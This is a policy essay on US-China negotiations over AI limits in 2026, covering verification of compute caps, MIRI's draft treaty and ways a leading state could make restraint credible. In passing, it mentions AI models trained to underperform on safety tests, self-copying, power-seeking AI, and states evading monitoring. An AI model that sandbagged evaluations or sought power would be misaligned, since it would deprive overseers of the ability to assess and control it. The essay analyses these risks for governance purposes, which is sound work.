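The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but that the United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global rules, which he thought could hamper innovation, while Xi called for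 human control.

The following day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The claim comes from his interview rather than from a published agreement. If Bessent was right, the understanding goes further than the one from November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

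### Whether China would accept a limit

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI for years. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee warned in a published safety framework that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

These statements do not show that China would accept a binding limit. In the earlier example, the challenger gains whenever it persuades the leader to pause, whether or not it intends to pause itself. We would expect calls for human control like Xi's from a worried government, but also from one that hoped to catch up. His calls also commit China to little, because he has not said what human control would forbid.

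China's other requests would help it compete. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Roytburg describes looser American chip controls as one of Xi's main aims for the September summit. In July, China also launched an international AI organization with 29 member countries and no major Western democracy. It presents the organization as a way to share AI more widely, which is a different aim from restraining it.

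Chinese companies are investing heavily too. The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. China also declined to endorse nonbinding guidelines on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

China may still be open to a limit, since Rendall and colleagues see few signs that it is racing to superintelligence. The United States could find out by proposing one that required each country to stop specific work and let the other check that it had. If China refused, American sceptics would have better evidence for their doubts, and if it accepted, the two governments could start negotiating the details.

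### Which conditions held

| Condition | The United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lead expected to shrink | No. Trump expected the United States to stay ahead |
| Strong fear of loss of control | Not on the part of the president, but some AI executives were worried |
| Continuing would provoke an attack | Little sign that officials expected this |
| Cheating visible in time | No. The two countries had agreed on no monitoring |
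| Limit would leave it ahead | Unclear, because neither government had proposed specific terms |
| Lasting compensation | None offered publicly in exchange for limits on AI |
| Resistance at home | Partly. Public concern was high and some companies had slowed down |

Of the conditions under which a leader would accept limits, domestic resistance came closest to being met. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the institute.

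ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their AI development that September. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Anthropic was in much the same position as a leader that pauses while its challenger races, except that its own government had not paused either.

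The two countries were already trading concessions, including tariff cuts, but neither is publicly known to have offered any in return for restraint on AI. The United States instead used chip controls to try to extend its lead.

If the commitment problem were the main obstacle in 2026, we would expect American officials to want a limit but doubt that China would keep it. Trump instead said he did not want one. He argued that regulation would hamper innovation and that whoever won in AI would win overall, and he dismissed the danger that would make restraint worthwhile. A simpler and better explanation is that he wanted an advantage, disliked regulation and doubted the risk.

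His position still partly fits the power-shift account, since he expected the American lead to bring large gains. But there is no sign that the two governments looked for a deal that would compensate the United States and failed because neither could trust the other to keep it. Private records could show otherwise, as they have for some Cold War decisions.

The incident channel is easier to explain because, like Cold War hotlines, it might prevent an accident from becoming a crisis without requiring either side to give up relative power. The United States could therefore propose it while rejecting limits.

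A president who took loss of control more seriously might want a limit, but would face the problem Amodei described. China might continue while American companies stopped, and nothing the two governments had agreed by November 2026 would let the United States detect this in time.

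## How limits on AI could be made credible

Under an agreement to limit frontier AI, both countries would promise not to build AI beyond a certain point, and the leader would also have to promise not to use its remaining lead to crush the challenger. Inspectors could check much of the first promise, because frontier AI takes a great deal of equipment to build. They could not check the second in advance, because it concerns what a government will do later, when it may be much more powerful.

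### What inspectors could count

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but the chips that provide the computing power are physical objects that few companies can make. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan produces most of those chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), therefore concentrates on chips.

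The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification, governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do.

Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a known data centre. A country could evade this by hiding chips it already owned, smuggling in others, or using gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as good for AI. But the world's supply of chips is limited, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret project.

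Satellites can identify large data centres by their size and power supply but cannot show what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. A country could also spread its training across many small sites. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will soon be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

To check training runs, inspectors could require data centres to declare their work, then repeat a sample of it and compare the results. They could also measure power use and network traffic, or slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. A developer might split a large training run into a thousand small jobs. If inspectors checked a random 1% of all jobs, they would almost certainly examine at least one of these, but they would still have to recognize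 it as part of a larger run.

Governments could also test models before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a rule that bars developers from deploying powerful models widely until evaluators find the risks manageable. A developer could cheat by submitting one model and releasing another, or by training a model to do badly on the tests. It could also keep a dangerous model for its own use. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing power instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on safety tests.

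### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a complete draft treaty. The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
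| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, released in 2024. Under the limit, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working at half their top speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest work without supervision, but would struggle to train a banned model in secret.

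Inspectors and cameras would monitor the declared sites continuously. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the governing council, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The proposal therefore relies heavily on each country's own intelligence services to catch the other cheating. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's AI projects. Disruption would be easier once the violator's chips were in a few known places.

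Mazarr's objection to mutual sabotage also applies to enforcing a treaty by disruption, since a violator that was a nuclear power would be difficult to disrupt. A treaty would at least define what counted as a violation, which the sabotage proposal leaves unclear.

Breakout could also be fast, because the chips would still exist. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, and a hundred times as many in twelve days. Occasional inspections would be useless against such a site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and estimate that breakout might take a country a decade or more if everyone scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

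Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, so it would suit only a leading state that feared losing control of AI more than it valued winning. They say neither government was worried enough in 2025.

### The case that AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states could ever accept inspections of AI. Their chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues adds AI to the "dead zone" from their 2023 study, the group of technologies that inspectors could not check without seeing too much sensitive information.

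An AI system that plans deliveries may also be able to coordinate a drone attack. To tell what a country was using it for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces used it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because countries mix AI with their other military technology, whereas they keep nuclear plants separate.

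They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies. Its members would try to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by marking military systems with a digital watermark or running them on special chips and separate networks. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The cartel would not limit how capable AI could become.

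Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies faced losing up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A serious weakness of the cartel is that a government could hide a military system by leaving off the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe say the idea depends on three conditions: no country can keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings only limited gains, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. The first two conditions rule out the large, fast power shift that makes arms control hardest. A cartel might help with ordinary military competition, but it would do little for a government that feared a decisive strategic advantage or loss of control.

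### Whether checks can protect secrets

Harack and colleagues reply that earlier studies, including the one from 2023, overlooked ways to test data without revealing it. Their method relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the code again, but the code does not reveal what is in the file. A check would work roughly like this:

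1. As a data centre trains a model, monitoring equipment produces codes for the data and programs involved.
2. The developer later sends the actual data and programs, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there calculate the codes again, which shows whether the developer has sent the right files.
4. The computers test whether the training followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

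The inspecting country can keep its tests secret too. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to pass them, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons might reveal dangerous information.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data without showing that data to one another. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip is processing it.

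Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets, because the chips' designers did not expect the United States or China to attack it. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is therefore still strong for the most sensitive AI. But its strength now depends partly on whether engineers can build something more secure, so AI need not stay in the dead zone permanently.

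Human inspectors would still have to confirm that the monitoring equipment covered all of a site's chips. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors would learn few secrets by walking through a data centre, where they would mostly see the building and its machines. The risk of exposing secrets is greater on a military base, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest that inspectors could approve and seal a small data centre inside a shipping container, which the armed forces could then move to a secret location.

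The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, and Harack and colleagues also expect detailed limits on AI weapons to remain very hard to check. They disagree about large data centres, where Harack and colleagues think governments could verify compliance with rules within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has bottlenecks that governments could control. Vaynman and Volpe say it does not, citing DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls. Harack and colleagues point to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes chips. Both sides can be partly right. Because few companies can make the best chips, inspectors can more easily count new ones, but a developer can still do a lot with the chips it already has.

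### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could soon be trained on the 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unsupervised.

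| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

The treaty's technical staff could lower the limits, but enforcing them would eventually require monitoring ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring might be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

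Limits on research are the weakest part of the treaty. A researcher can develop an idea without unusual equipment, and a government could keep inspectors away from anyone who knew about a secret project. Harack and colleagues consider it probably infeasible to monitor all the relevant people, so they would extend checks to smaller data centres instead. That would be expensive and would eventually face the same problem with ordinary computers.

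AI may make the problem worse by doing AI research itself. The draft treaty mainly limits training, on the assumption that nobody has yet built AI that can greatly speed up this research. If somebody has, inspectors would also need to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more intrusive. Hardware limits could still slow progress, since better algorithms would take a country further if it had more chips. But they look more suited to a pause of a few years than to the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

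### The promise not to crush a rival

Even a fully verified limit on AI could leave the United States ahead, and China might fear how the United States would use that lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They want to make preventive war less likely, but the same reassurance could also make a challenger more willing to accept a limit.

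A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work |
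| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Valuable assets left with a third party |

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by crushing its rival, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival does not know which kind it faces. If the rival attacks now, each side will lose 40 in the war.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking a public pledge. With a penalty of 10, it would still gain 90, so the penalty would have to be at least 100 to deter it. A deposit that the leader would forfeit would also have to be at least 100, but it would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the leader afterwards.

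Sunk costs work even less well. A restrained leader would give up as much as 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 140, because it would also get the chance to crush its rival. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

### Why power weakens promises

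Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. The more power a leading state could gain by breaking its promise, the larger the penalty needed to deter it, but that gain in power would also weaken most penalties. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a country by refusing to cooperate with it later, which might matter little to a country that could dominate them. Losing a financial deposit could also matter less, since a deposit worth 10% of American output today would be worth only 1% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

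The second difficulty, the "type shift problem", is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Most theories of signalling assume instead that a government is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. If intentions can change, even a sincere American pledge could give China little evidence of how the United States would behave ten years later. Gorbachev had a similar reason to doubt Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

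### Taking the option away

The United States could instead try to make itself unable to crush its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers could build AI that lacks dangerous military abilities, or that refuses to help attack another country even if its operators order it to.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse to design weapons so reliably, and China would need proof that no other, secret system existed. AI that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without its restrictions. The designers could try to make AI pass its restrictions on to every later system, but that would make a mistake in its goals harder to correct, which could increase the risk of losing control of it.

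Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative devices:

- In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to recapture them, but it would then have to strike two targets at once.
- Active shields are weapons that work only in response to an attack. Both countries would have to trust the weapon to recognize an attack, and each would have reason to look for ways to fool it. A simpler lock that disabled a missile over certain territory would be harder to deceive.
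- Under automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger the shutdown of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which sanctions would return automatically unless the UN Security Council voted to stop them.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and they do not claim that it should. They think credible restraint would be very hard to achieve if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though great political effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible.

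They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China is unsure. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were crushed and 40 if it attacked now, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of being crushed above 20%. It thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the leader will get there first if so, and a 60% chance that the leader would then abuse it. That puts the chance of being crushed at about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers only the last figure to 50%, the chance of being crushed falls to 18% and the rival waits.

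Patell and Guest suggest several measures that might provide such reassurance. Developers could add respect for sovereignty to the published rules for their AI models, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a larger say before a first strike or a covert attack. It would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long, and an attack using advanced AI could be over much sooner.

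These measures require little sacrifice, which makes them feasible but also limits what they prove. They would help most with a rival that was already close to choosing to wait, and least if AI progress suddenly convinced China that a decisive advantage was possible and near.

### What is ready

| Mechanism | When governments could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for large data centres | Now, probably down to about 10,000 H100s | Sites with fewer than 100 chips are much harder to find |
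| Inspectors at declared sites | Now, if governments let them in | They cannot repeatedly check millions of chips |
| Confidential computing | Now, for commercial models | It may not withstand an attack by a great power |
| Monitoring equipment outside the chips | Perhaps within months for a first version | Nobody knows how hard it would be to install everywhere |
| Neutral data centre | After a few years of work | It must protect each country's secrets from the other |
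| New controls inside the chips | Two to five years to develop, and longer to spread | Neither side could easily prove that they had no hidden purpose |
| Pledges, AI rules on sovereignty and oversight by Congress | Now | A large power shift could outweigh them |
| Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation | Uncertain | They need new technology or a great sacrifice of national control |

Monitoring equipment outside AI chips looks more promising than new controls built into them. Engineers can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip only by destroying it, so a government could not be sure what a foreign design contained. Monitoring equipment can use simpler, older kinds of chip, which the two countries could test or even manufacture together.

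The United States and China could start making limits on AI credible without first agreeing to any. They could declare their largest data centres, test monitoring equipment together and keep new AI chips away from military bases. None of these steps would require the leading state to slow down, so they avoid the main reason for refusing arms control. They would still raise concerns about secrecy, and the leading state might suspect that a limit would follow.

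Waiting also has drawbacks, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious preparations would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before governments could verify rules for data centres on a large scale.
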